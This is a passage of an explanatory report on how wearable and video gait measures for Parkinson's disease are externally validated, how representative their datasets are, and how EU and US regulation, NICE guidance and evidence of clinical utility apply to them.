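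The Mobilise-D patients were mild cases, with freezes of about a second that even people found hard to label. When a third rater labelled 29 of the recordings, the ICC with the original labels was 0.757 for time frozen and 0.543 for the number of freezes, so part of the apparent model error is disagreement about the labels.

Judged by F1 score alone, the model would seem to have improved outside Leuven. In recordings that contained freezing, its F1 score rose from 0.291 at Leuven to an average of 0.390 in the outside cohorts. But in recordings without freezing, false alarms rose from 0.3 to 1.7 per recording. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher F1 score to the higher prevalence of freezing in the outside cohorts, where people spent 20% of the time frozen, compared with 11% at Leuven.

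The average of 0.562 also slightly overstates how well the model performs on outside data, because Yang and colleagues compared three network designs on the outside cohorts and kept the best. The other two averaged 0.494 and 0.438. About 29% of the Mobilise-D cohort also came from Leuven, the training centre.

The fine-tuned results are no longer external validation, because each comes from cross-validation within the new cohort. They do show that a small amount of local data can greatly improve performance. However, a network trained from scratch on the same 50 minutes of data beat the fine-tuned one in three of the six cohorts, with an ICC of 0.932 at Stanford and 0.961 at Twente. Fine-tuning an existing model is therefore not always better than training a new one, although Stanford's seven patients are too few to be conclusive.

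An earlier detector found 88% to 95% of freezes in two outside datasets of 12 and 7 people, but Yang and colleagues note that it also raised many false alarms. A high detection rate alone doesn't show that a detector works, because one that labelled everything as freezing would find 100% of freezes.

### Walking speed at the wrist, with a biobank behind it

ElderNet, a model for wrist sensors, was first trained on unlabelled recordings from more than 100,000 people in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Training on unlabelled data lets a network learn general patterns of arm movement before it is trained for a specific task. Brand, Kluge and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of wrist-worn daily living accelerometer data improves the automated detection*, first used this approach to find walking in the recordings. Brand, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous assessment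 of daily-living gait*, then trained the model to estimate walking speed, using data from Mobilise-D volunteers who also wore the reference system with pressure insoles.

| | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18 older adults, most of them patients | 11 healthy young adults |
| Mean absolute error | 0.088 m/s | 0.083 m/s |
| Error as a share of speed | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| ICC | 0.87 | 0.87 |

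These results used walking that the reference system had already located. When ElderNet also detected the walking itself, the ICC for each person's average speed was 0.92 in the internal test and 0.77 in the external one. The error was smaller in the external test, at 0.064 compared with 0.106 m/s. The ICC was probably lower because young adults differ less from one another in speed.

The model performed well in the external test, but on an easier group. The young adults came from the same project and had similar 2.5-hour recordings, and healthy people walk more regularly than patients do. In the internal test, the error was largest in multiple sclerosis, at 0.12 m/s, and the external test doesn't show how the model would perform on such patients at another hospital. Training on the biobank recordings may have improved the model, which beat an identical network without that training in the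 external test. But the evidence that it is accurate comes from 29 people, because none of the biobank's 100,000 participants had a reference speed to test against.

### When the outside data are too different

In *A Dual-Task Gait Fusion Framework for Classifying Parkinson’s Disease Severity*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on WearGait-PD, a public dataset of people walking with motion sensors and pressure insoles. The model uses one recording of ordinary walking and one of walking with turns to sort patients into three severity groups. Its accuracy was 90.2% in cross-validation on 87 patients and 84.3% on 93 patients from an older public dataset, which looks like a modest loss.

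The older dataset was recorded with force sensors under the feet and no motion sensors, while people walked as usual. The model requires 66 channels from each of two walks, and the paper does not explain how the team filled in the missing channels or what it used in place of the walk that included turns. None of the 93 patients belonged to the mildest group, so the model was not tested on one of its three groups. The middle group had 83 patients and the most severe had 10. Always answering "middle" would have been right 89% of the time, which is more often than the model was.

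Balanced accuracy, the average of the share correct in each group, is fairer here. Always guessing the same group would score 50%, and the model scored 82.1%. The two accuracies imply that it classified about 85% of the middle group and 8 of the 10 severe patients correctly. That is better than chance, but the 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 10 runs from about 49% to 94%. The paper's margin of ±1.9 points measures variation between repeated training runs on the same patients and leaves out the uncertainty from having so few of them.

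A failure would have been just as hard to interpret, because the sensors, the task or the patients could each have caused it. Yu and colleagues describe the result as a test of robustness across datasets and acknowledge the missing group. The test offers almost no guidance to a hospital that wants to use the original sensors on its own patients.

### PD-GaitState in six outside cohorts

A stricter example of moving a fixed model uses video instead of wearable sensors. In *Computer vision-derived gait-state tracking of acute treatment response in Parkinson’s disease*, Lange, Adaçay and colleagues (2026) built a score called PD-GaitState from 53 patients with electrodes implanted for deep brain stimulation. They filmed each patient with medication and stimulation off, and again with both on. Software reconstructed the body's movement in three dimensions, and a linear model trained to tell the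 two states apart reached an AUROC of 0.88 in cross-validation. A higher score means the patient moves more like a treated patient, and one unit is one standard deviation of the scores in the original group.

The team then fixed the features, scaling and coefficients and applied the score to 266 people from six outside cohorts, but only some of them had the data needed to test whether the score was right. One cohort of 97 had no clinical ratings or medication records, so the team could check only that the software ran and produced plausible values. Four cohorts, with 110 people, had clinicians' ratings of gait. Two cohorts had recordings of the same people on and off medication, 19 in one and 17 in the other.

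The score rose with medication in both outside cohorts. The average rise, divided by the spread of individual changes, was 1.29 in the original patients and 0.92 and 0.84 in the outside cohorts. For the clinicians' gait rating, the same ratio was 0.83 in the original patients and 0.54 in the one outside cohort that had the rating. Lange and colleagues also report that the score improved in 84% of the outside patients and the rating in only 37%. This comparison is weaker evidence for the score, because the score can change by any amount and would show an improvement about half the time by chance. When only changes larger than the measurement error counted, the score and the rating performed equally well.

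The direction of the score transferred across cohorts better than its scale. Patients with worse gait ratings had lower scores in all four rated cohorts, but one extra point on the rating corresponded to a drop of 0.34 units in one cohort and 1.06 in another. This resembles a calibration failure. A hospital could use the score to see whether a patient had moved towards the treated state, but a fixed severity threshold might correspond to different levels of severity in different places.

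In one outside cohort, the correlation between walking speed alone and the gait rating reached −0.84, while the strongest for PD-GaitState was −0.77. PD-GaitState did better in 21 new patients at the original hospital, where it detected the effect of stimulation and speed did not. But speed is hard to measure with a single camera, so a better measurement might have reduced this difference.

The outside centres supplied finished three-dimensional reconstructions because they could not easily share videos of patients. The step from video to body movement therefore remains untested outside the original hospital. The equivalent for a wearable sensor would be testing the final formula on another laboratory's stride lengths without running the software on that laboratory's raw acceleration data.

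### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask

Two tools help readers find such problems. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what a paper on a clinical prediction model should report. Researchers should state where the data came from, how they chose participants and the sample size, how they defined the outcome and how they handled missing data. They should also describe how the test data differ from the training data, report discrimination and calibration with their uncertainty, give enough detail for others to run the model, and say whether a protocol, the data and the code are available.

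PROBAST+AI, from Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), helps reviewers judge the quality of a study, which complete reporting does not guarantee. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, in four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Reviewers also judge whether the study applies to the patients and setting they are interested in.

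The studies above would have problems in different areas. The change of sensors in the WearGait-PD study is a problem with the predictors, and having only ten severe patients is a problem for the analysis. Yang and colleagues chose a network design by its external scores, which is also an analysis problem. Lange and colleagues disclose that they had no registered protocol and that the clinicians who rated gait knew which treatment each patient was on. Yu and colleagues built a model that outputs probabilities but left calibration to future work.

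Neither tool sets a minimum accuracy. Both were also written for models that diagnose or predict, so some of their questions are awkward to apply to a freezing detector or a speed estimate.

### Whether any external test is enough

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, a 2023 paper by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, argues that a model that performs well in one hospital may not perform well in the next, because patients, measurements and care differ between places and change over time. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues went further the same year and proposed replacing external validation with repeated checks at each site that uses a model.

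The freezing results support the first argument. If outside cohorts vary as those six did, a rough 95% prediction range for the ICC in a seventh runs from 0.13 to 0.99. The average of 0.562 is therefore almost no help in predicting how the model will perform on a particular clinic's patients. The spread is more informative, and estimating it takes several outside cohorts.

Replacing external tests altogether with local checks is harder to justify. A local check needs labelled recordings, and a small clinic might have only ten patients who freeze. With so few, chance can make a good model fail or a poor one pass. Clinics can also learn from external tests which faults to look for, such as false alarms when patients stop on purpose. External tests also keep weak models from reaching clinics.

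A drug trial needs one fixed model, checked on a sample of labelled recordings from its different sites before enrolment starts. If each of 40 sites fine-tuned a freezing detector to its own raters, the same patient could score differently at each site, and the trial would no longer have a single endpoint. A clinic that only follows its own patients can adapt the model more freely, as long as it tests the adapted version on labelled recordings from patients not used to adapt it.

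How much work a local check takes depends on what the model measures or predicts. For walking speed, a physiotherapist can time a few patients over a measured distance and compare the results with the sensor's. For freezing of gait, someone has to label video. For a probability of Parkinson's, the clinic needs confirmed diagnoses, which can take years, from people like those it will test, including many who turn out not to have the disease.

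## Representative and diverse data: whom the evidence covers

A gait measure can pass tests at several hospitals and still fail for people none of them recruited, such as patients who walk with a frame. Regulators and researchers therefore ask for "representative" or "diverse" data, but they use these words in three different ways. They may mean that the sample must match the intended users, that it must include enough people from each group, or that the measure must be shown to work equally well in every group.

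Suppose a model flags patients whose gait freezes, and one in ten of the patients it is meant for walks with a frame. Among patients who freeze, the model flags 95% of those who walk without a frame and 75% of those who use one. The developer can test it on either of two samples of 200 people who freeze.

| | Sample that mirrors the users | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| People without a frame | 180 | 100 |
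| People with a frame | 20 | 100 |
| Overall sensitivity | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The mirrored sample shows the overall performance a clinic should expect, but it has too few frame users to measure how well the model works for them. The balanced sample has enough, but its overall figure underestimates performance in a real clinic unless the developer weights the two groups nine to one. The model misses a quarter of the frame users whichever sample is used. A model can also perform equally across groups and still be poor for all of them.

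A dataset can include many people from a group and still misrepresent that group. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, distinguish this problem from having too few people from the group. For example, a hundred walking-frame users from one rehabilitation ward might walk quite differently from walking-frame users at home.

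Any report of equal performance across groups also has to include the statistic being compared. Parkinson's is about one and a half times as common in men as in women. If a screening model had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 in both sexes, and 3% of the men and 2% of the women had the disease, about 15% of the men it flagged would have Parkinson's but only 10% of the women. The model's positive predictive value would therefore be lower in women, despite its equal sensitivity and specificity.

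### How many people a subgroup needs

The uncertainty of a sensitivity depends on how many people with the condition are in the group:

95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of patients)

If a model detects 17 of 20 patients, its sensitivity is 0.85, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.16. If it detects 170 of 200, the sensitivity is the same but the margin shrinks to about 0.05. With only 20 patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be below 0.70 or well above 0.90, so a developer could not tell a good model from a mediocre one.

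Comparing two groups takes even more people. A study needs about 250 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.75. Few gait studies have that many patients in total, and dividing those patients by sex, two age bands and use of a walking aid produces eight subgroups. A non-significant difference between men and women in a study of 40 patients is therefore very weak evidence that the biomarker works equally well in both.

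Testing many subgroups can suggest differences that don't exist. If a model works equally well in everyone and a developer runs ten independent subgroup comparisons at the usual 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. The developer should choose the important subgroups in advance, based on how the sensor and algorithm work.

Validating a measure of walking speed takes fewer people than validating a yes-or-no result. If the errors in patients' average speeds have a standard deviation of 0.10 m/s, 20 patients are enough to estimate a group's bias to within about 0.05 m/s. That margin may be adequate for describing a group, but it is larger than the average decline in walking speed over two years in Parkinson's.

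### Which differences matter for gait

The table lists differences between people and places that can affect a gait measure. Some cause measurement errors, and others change how people walk for reasons unrelated to the disease under study.

| Difference | How it can change the number |
|---|---|
| Walking speed | Slow steps produce weaker peaks in acceleration, so software misses more of them |
| Walking aids | A frame carries some of the body's weight and keeps the hands from swinging, which weakens the signal at the wrist |
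| Severity | Shuffling and lopsided strides do not fit models built on regular walking |
| Other illnesses | Arthritis or heart failure can slow a patient whose Parkinson's has not changed |
| Age | Older people tend to walk more slowly and have more illnesses |
| Sex | Average height and body shape differ, and so can the form a disease takes |
| Height | Longer legs produce longer strides for the same rise and fall of the trunk |
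| Weight | Soft tissue under a belt lets the sensor tilt and wobble |
| Footwear | Soft soles dampen the impact of each step, and loose slippers encourage shuffling |
| Terrain | Slopes, stairs and snow change stride length and speed |
| Culture | Driving short distances reduces walking, and taking shoes off at the door changes indoor gait |

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of participants, because height correlates with some gait measures more than others. *Real-world walking speed as a digital biomarker and outcome measure* summarises a study of 91 healthy people who wore the ActiMyo sensor. In adults, height correlated with stride length but not with speed. In participants aged 5 to 17, it correlated strongly with median stride length and median speed, but only weakly with SV95C. Median stride length was the only measure that increased in the younger group after a year,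 presumably because the children had grown. Researchers who used stride length in a trial with children could mistake growth for a benefit of the drug unless the trial had a comparison group of the same age.

Height also enters the calculation directly when software infers stride length from the movement of the trunk. In the simplest pendulum model,

step length = 2 × √(2 × leg length × rise − rise²)

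where rise is how far the trunk moves up and down during a step. Because the rise is small, step length is roughly proportional to the square root of leg length. If a clerk enters a height that is 10% too great, and the software estimates leg length from it, the patient's calculated speed will be about 5% too high.

### Ethnicity and income

Skin colour has no obvious direct way to affect an accelerometer, which records only movement, whereas optical sensors, such as those that measure blood oxygen, shine light through the skin. Body proportions could more plausibly cause errors, since the ratio of leg length to height varies between people and, on average, between populations. The pendulum model suggests that the effect would be small. If one group had legs 4% longer than another at the same height, the software would underestimate the longer-legged group's walking speed by about 2%, or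 0.02 m/s at ordinary speeds. The error would also stay much the same from visit to visit, so it would largely cancel out when a trial measured change.

Income could matter more, because it affects where people walk. Someone in a small flat beside a busy road has fewer opportunities for long walks than someone with a garden and a park nearby. A measure based on long walks could then rate the first person as less healthy, even if both walk equally well. Alderman and colleagues describe a similar mistake in an algorithm for allocating health care that used past spending to estimate medical need. It underestimated how ill Black patients were, because the health system had allocated too few resources to them.

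These are arguments about mechanisms, and there is very little evidence to test them. The 2026 review of walking speed gives participants' age and sex in its summary of the included studies, but not their ethnicity or income. The Mobilise-D registry tables also omit ethnicity and income. Without these data, nobody can check whether a measure is less accurate or less meaningful for a particular ethnic or income group.

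### Who took part in Mobilise-D

The Mobilise-D clinical validation study is a good test case because it is large and its registry summary describes the participants in some detail. The table combines the figures that Mobilise-D reported for the four conditions.

| | Parkinson's disease | Multiple sclerosis | COPD | Hip fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 531 | 556 | 549 | 505 |
| Recruiting sites | Kiel, Erlangen, Leuven, Newcastle, Tel Aviv | Kiel, Erlangen, Sheffield, Milan | Athens, Barcelona, Grosshansdorf, Leuven, London, Newcastle, Zurich | Montpellier, Trondheim, Oslo, Stuttgart, Heidelberg |
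| Typical age | 66 | 52 | 68 | 78 |
| Women | 35% | 65% | 37% | 65% |
| College degree or higher | 54% | 18% | Not given | 24% |
| Walking aid | Not given | 24% indoors, 58% outdoors | 8% | 55% indoors, 68% outdoors |

Women make up half of the four groups combined, but only 35% of the Parkinson's group. About 40% of people with Parkinson's are women, so the shortfall is modest, and the group's 189 women are enough to analyze most measures separately in women. Women are less well represented among participants with primary progressive multiple sclerosis, where they were only 17 of 57.

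The Parkinson's cohort, which Yarnall and colleagues call "representative", represents people with mild to moderate disease who attend research clinics, but not everyone with Parkinson's. All 531 participants were in the first three of the five Hoehn and Yahr stages, so the cohort included no one in stage 4, when people are severely disabled but can still walk. Participants' typical score on a 30-point cognitive test was 27 at every stage, so the cohort probably includes few people with dementia, who may also find it harder to wear a sensor correctly.

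More than half of the Parkinson's patients had a college degree, three times the share among multiple sclerosis patients. The Parkinson's patients were older, and older generations usually have fewer degrees, so age does not explain the gap. Differences between national school systems may explain some of it. The tables for multiple sclerosis and hip fracture group people with little schooling with "others", so readers cannot tell how many had left school early.

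A single figure for walking-aid use across the whole project would be misleading. Only 44 people with COPD used an aid, and the proportion rose from 2% in the group with the best lung function to 19% in the group with the worst. Among patients recovering from a hip fracture, 25% used an aid indoors in the first two weeks, when they hardly walked, compared with 91% in the following weeks and 36% in the group that had been recovering longest. An algorithm that fails with walking frames would therefore do the most damage in the middle of recovery, when researchers running a trial would hope to see improvement.

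Recruitment sites were also unevenly spread across levels of severity. Of the 91 people with the mildest Parkinson's, 44 came from Tel Aviv and none from Newcastle. Of the 100 hip-fracture patients in the earliest phase, 92 came from Trondheim or Oslo. How much those patients walked depended partly on ward routine, so the results may not apply to hospitals that get patients out of bed earlier or later than these did. Among people with COPD, 34% of the mildest group wore a different model of sensor, compared with 14% to 18% of the other severity groups. A difference between cities or devices could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the disease.

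The tables omit important characteristics such as height, footwear and type of housing. Only the COPD table gives body mass index or a breakdown of other illnesses. Nearly a third of the COPD patients had arthritis and 13% had chronic heart failure, but just nine people had a neurological disease, so the study provides little evidence about people with both COPD and Parkinson's. The multiple sclerosis table also contains an obvious error, with 204 people in the falls row for a group of 57.

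Even complete tables would not show whether the sensor was equally accurate for everyone, because the participants wore it without a reference system. However large the cohort, its data can show how the measures relate to health in different groups but not how large the measurement errors are. The evidence on those errors comes from the much smaller study with pressure insoles, which had only 9 to 17 people per condition in daily life.

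### People missing from the data

Missing data can make a sample unrepresentative even when a study recruits the right people. Yarnall and colleagues assessed 601 people with Parkinson's and 232 controls, but had walking data for only 531 and 221 of them, respectively. Compliance was high overall, but data were missing for 11.6% of patients, the group the measure is meant for, compared with 4.7% of controls, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

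If the 70 missing patients walked like the other 531, losing them would only make the estimates less precise. But suppose the 531 averaged 0.90 m/s and the missing 70 would have averaged 0.60 m/s. The true average for all 601 would then be about 0.865 m/s, so the study's estimate would be 0.035 m/s too high, which equals nearly two years of decline at the average rate for Parkinson's.

Losses can be much larger in small studies. The walking-speed review describes a trial in two inherited muscle diseases that enrolled 18 people, but only ten were included in the sensor analysis. Of the other eight, three could not walk, two never received a sensor, and three recorded fewer than 22 days. Nearly a quarter of the 13 who could walk and had a sensor were therefore excluded for recording too little.

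People who stay in a study may contribute very different amounts of data. In a 25-week trial in sarcopenia, 192 of 217 patients supplied 9,668 days of recordings, an average of about 50 days per person. Some wore the sensor far more than they were asked, and others far less. If researchers pooled all the days, someone with 150 days would count 15 times as much as someone with ten. Averaging within each person first gives everyone equal weight, although averages based on few days are less reliable.

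Selection begins before anyone puts on a sensor. Alderman and colleagues point out that people with impaired mobility may be less able to attend a trial's screening appointment, so in a gait study the condition being studied can keep people out. Others decline because they are ill, busy or uneasy about being monitored at home. A study that uses participants' own smartphones also excludes anyone without a suitable one, unless it lends them a device.

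Researchers have no recordings from people who decline to take part, so they know much less about them than about those who stop wearing the sensor. They can at least count how many people they invited, how many declined and why, and compare the age, sex and use of walking aids of those who declined with those of the participants. The 2026 review rated the overall quality of the research studies it assessed as good, but found that their most common weaknesses were unclear representativeness and missing outcome data.

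Statistical weighting can partly correct for underrepresented groups. If only half of the people who use walking frames supply data, each of them can be counted twice. This works only if researchers recorded who used a frame, and if the users who supplied data walk like those who did not. Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing entirely, such as people with stage 4 Parkinson's in the Mobilise-D study.

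### What regulators and researchers ask for

The FDA's August 2026 paper lists age, sex and other illnesses among the patient characteristics to consider, but not ethnicity or income. Instructions and controls should suit the intended users' language and their sensory, motor and cognitive abilities, and sponsors should assess how dropout affects the measure. The paper refers developers of AI software to separate guidance. None of this sets a minimum number of people for any group.

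The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used in high-risk systems, but these do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the data used to train, tune and test a model must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the groups on whom the system will be used, and developers must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting. Developers must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination.

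Article 10 therefore covers the first two demands, a suitable mix of people and adequate data on each group, more directly than the third, equal accuracy across groups. Developers must look for harmful biases and reduce them, but they do not have to achieve equal accuracy. The article also sets no threshold for "sufficiently" representative data. A developer of a gait biomarker could reasonably argue that the term means including enough walking-frame users to measure the error in that group, but a regulator would still have to decide whether 20 or 200 was enough.

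The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The regulation also allows developers, under strict safeguards, to process sensitive personal data, including ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This gives them a lawful way to check for differences between ethnic groups that they could not otherwise see.

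The rule may change again before it takes effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes a new power to limit Article 10 where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. MedTech Europe, an industry association, had wanted high-risk AI rules for medical technology to operate through device law alone, but did not secure this (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). However, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework.

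The Act also exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A gait algorithm that a university uses only to study walking would probably fall outside Article 10, but it could fall under the article if it were sold to clinics as a medical device. The study participants might be the same in both cases, so a developer who hopes to sell the software later should record the participants' characteristics from the start.

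The STANDING Together recommendations, published by Alderman and colleagues, are more specific about what to record. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to them. Of the 29 recommendations, 18 are for people who create health datasets and 11 are for people who use them. Creators should list the groups in the data and any known to be missing, explain how they recorded personal characteristics, and give the share of answers such as "unknown" or "other". They should also report how much data is missing, why, and whether this differs between groups.

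By these standards, the Mobilise-D tables are good on age, sex and severity but poor on ethnicity, income and, in three of the four conditions, education. The recommendations are voluntary, although funders and regulators could make them compulsory. They are meant to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist. They also allow creators to publish only group totals when individual details could identify a participant, as age, city and diagnosis together may in a rare disease.

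### Broad recruitment and rare diseases

A trial usually needs more people when its participants are more varied. If including milder and more severe patients raised the standard deviation of individual changes in walking speed from 0.15 to 0.20 m/s, the trial would need nearly 1.8 times as many people to detect the same effect. Parkinson's researchers can recruit the extra patients at added cost, but for a rare muscle disease, there may not be enough patients in the country.

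The review of walking speed favours focused projects, such as the qualification of SV95C in Duchenne, over broad ones such as Mobilise-D. The Duchenne sample was narrow, but the qualification covers only patients aged four and over who can still walk. Almost all patients with the disease are boys, so a sample of boys reflects the population. The review acknowledges that the result cannot be applied to other conditions without further validation.

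A narrow trial becomes a problem when doctors or companies apply its results more widely. Trials may exclude boys who already walk very slowly because they are likely to lose the ability to walk during the study, which leaves the drug's effect on their walking unknown. A sponsor can reduce this gap by enrolling them in a separate group that wears the sensor and receives the drug but does not count towards the main result. This would show whether the device works for them, but little about the drug's effect, because there would be no comparison group.

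Developers can also recruit more broadly for the accuracy study than for the drug trial, because testing whether a sensor detects the steps of someone with a walking frame takes an afternoon with a reference system rather than a year of treatment. People with other diseases can supply some of the evidence. Article 10 allows developers to meet its requirements with a combination of datasets, which should help where no single study is large enough. Developers would still need some patients with the rare disease itself, because a frame user recovering from a hip fracture may walk differently from one with a muscle disease.

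In Parkinson's disease, the case for a narrow sample is much weaker. There are many patients, and many of them are old, have other illnesses or need help to walk. A company may still choose a uniform group for an early trial, to find out cheaply whether a drug has any effect. But if it then wants to use the measure in ordinary patients, it has little excuse for not having tested the measure on them.

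## Use in patient care: device authorisation, clinical benefit and software updates

Drug trials compare group averages, in which random errors in a gait measure largely cancel. In patient care, a doctor may change someone's medication because of a single week's reading, in which those errors remain. Regulators therefore handle the two uses separately. When the European Medicines Agency qualified SV95C for trials in Duchenne, it did not authorise the sale of ankle sensors to clinics, and its opinion includes no guidance on treating a patient whose walking slows.

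Permission to sell a device does not make its output acceptable in a drug trial. Device authorities assess whether a product is safe and performs as its manufacturer claims, not whether a rise in its output would show that a drug helps. A company that uses an authorised wearable in a trial can reuse some of the technical evidence, but still has to justify the endpoint. A sensor system that meets the legal definition of a device also remains subject to device law during a trial, although the FDA has specific policies for that setting.

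### Routes to authorisation

In the United States, most moderate-risk devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer names a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

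The manufacturer of a freezing detector could choose an older movement recorder with the same intended use as its predicate. This keeps testing manageable, but clearance then depends on how good the older recorder was. If nobody showed that the recorder benefited patients, the new detector can be cleared without evidence of benefit too. Small losses in performance could also add up as each new device is compared with the last. If the first device detected 90% of freezes, and each of four successors detected 5% fewer than the one before, the last would detect 73%.

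Manufacturers can use the De Novo route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predicate, and the FDA assesses each device on its own merits. The first wearable intended to help diagnose Parkinson's from gait would probably use this route. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which is the most demanding route.

In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. The manufacturer compiles technical documentation and a clinical evaluation. For most devices above the lowest risk class, a notified body checks both. Notified bodies are independent certifiers designated by national authorities. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls above the lowest class, so the maker of gait-report software for adjusting Parkinson's medication cannot certify it alone. The regulation also requires a clinical benefit, but a positive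 effect on how doctors manage patients can count as one.

The AI Act adds to the manufacturer's duties under device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer must then meet requirements for risk management, logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. A trained freezing detector would normally count as high-risk. A help function in the same app would not be a safety component merely because it is there, since the European Union has excluded functions that only assist users or add convenience.

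The amended Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, but its duties for medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The Commission's proposal to make device law the main framework is still under negotiation. Member states began examining it article by article in March 2026, and the European Parliament is expected to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report from the Council of the EU. For now, manufacturers have to plan for both sets of rules.

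### Medical claims and general wellness

Whether a company needs FDA authorisation to sell a watch that estimates walking speed depends largely on the watch's intended use. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) sets out the rules. US law does not treat software as a device if its purpose is to encourage a healthy lifestyle and it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Some other low-risk products are legally devices, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against them. These include products that relate a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of a chronic disease, where that link is well accepted.

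In January 2026, the FDA explained how this policy applies to wearables that estimate physiological values such as blood pressure. The product must be low risk and have a wellness purpose. It must not be intended to diagnose, prevent or treat a disease, or to replace an authorised device. It must not prompt specific clinical action, and it may show values that mimic clinical ones only if the company has validated them.

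The table applies these rules to messages that a walking app might display.

| Message | Likely status |
|---|---|
| "You walked faster this week than last week." | General wellness |
| "Regular walking can help reduce your risk of heart disease." | General wellness, without enforcement |
| "You froze more often this week. Ask about a higher dose." | Medical device |
| "Your walking pattern suggests Parkinson's disease." | Medical device |

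The boundary moved recently. Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*, a law firm's commentary, describes the January policy as a step back from a warning letter the FDA sent the wearable company WHOOP in July 2025 about its "Blood Pressure Insights" feature. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new guidance does not specifically address AI-enabled products, so a company that adds AI analysis to a wearable may not know which side of the boundary its product falls on.

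The same algorithm could produce all four messages in the table, so wellness status doesn't indicate accuracy. A patient may also show the weekly speed to a neurologist, who then uses it to adjust treatment. The company never claimed the number was good enough for that, and no regulator has checked whether it is.

### STAT-ON and PDMonitor

Two authorised wearables report freezing of gait in Parkinson's disease. STAT-ON is a single sensor worn on a belt, and PDMonitor uses five sensors worn on the wrists, ankles and waist. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, assessed both alongside three other products in *Devices for remote monitoring of Parkinson's disease* (2023).

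All five devices had regulatory approval, and their makers intended them for use alongside clinical assessment. The review team found 77 publications with results, which NICE reports were unevenly spread.

| Device | Worn on | Reports freezing | Publications | Price in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAT-ON | Waist | Yes | 15 | £1,600 a year |
| PDMonitor | Wrists, ankles, waist | Yes | 1 | £12,000, or £350 a month |
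| Personal KinetiGraph (PKG) | Wrist | No | 57 | £225 per use |
| Kinesia 360 | Wrist and ankle | No | 3 | £224 a month |
| KinesiaU | Wrist (smartwatch) | No | 1 | £64 a month |

A patient wears STAT-ON on at least five days, for at least 24 hours in total. The software then reports gait measures, freezing, falls, involuntary movements, and the periods when medication is working ("on") and not working ("off"). It does not measure tremor, so a doctor could not use it to assess a patient whose main complaint is a shaking hand.

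Manufacturers do not have to publish the full file behind a CE mark, so outsiders have to judge these devices mainly from published studies. *Comparison of the Results of a Parkinson's Holter Monitor With Patient Diaries* (Pérez-López, Hernández-Vara and colleagues, 2022) tested STAT-ON against patients' diaries in real conditions of use. That setting is a strength, but a diary depends on the patient noticing each change and writing it down. *Feasibility of a wearable inertial sensor to assess motor complications and treatment* (Caballol, Bayés and colleagues, 2023) examined whether sensor readings changed after doctors adjusted treatment. Because the study was observational, it could show that the readings respond, but not that patients did better because a doctor had seen the readings.

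*Toward objective monitoring of Parkinson's disease motor symptoms using a wearable device* describes two studies of PDMonitor with 65 patients and 28 healthy people. In the first phase, which was for gathering data, participants wore the sensors in a clinic for two to six hours while neurologists rated their symptoms every half hour. Comparing the software with a neurologist in a clinic doesn't show how well it distinguishes a freeze from an ordinary pause at home.

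NICE's committee was wary of all comparisons between a device's results and clinicians' or patients' own assessments, because a device that measures symptoms more accurately than they do will look inaccurate. This could happen, but the comparison can also make a device trained on clinicians' ratings look more accurate than it is.

NICE recommended all five devices only conditionally, as options for monitoring patients to inform treatment. Users must help collect evidence on how the devices affect resources, how much and for how long they improve symptoms or quality of life, and how often the NHS uses them. Buyers must also control the cost. NICE says it has since renumbered the guidance from DG51 to HTG657 without changing the recommendations. STAT-ON's CE mark lets a hospital buy it, but under NICE's guidance the hospital should treat its value as unproven.

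### Clinical utility: whether patients do better

A measure has clinical utility if using it improves patients' outcomes. For that to happen, the doctor has to learn something new from the measure and make a different decision that helps the patient. Even a perfectly accurate count of freezing episodes will not help a patient if no change in treatment would reduce the freezing.

Castro Mejia, Sapienza and colleagues, in *Consensus on the clinical utility of digital mobility outcomes* (2025), use a broader definition that also accepts better diagnosis, decision-making or prevention, compared with standard care. Twelve experts from Mobilise-D's Parkinson's group agreed on a framework over three rounds. It has three categories, each with two uses:

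| Category | Uses |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing disease | Improving the diagnostic procedure; predicting risk |
| Evaluating the patient | Detecting deterioration in time; supporting clinical judgement |
| Evaluating treatment | Choosing a treatment; monitoring the response |

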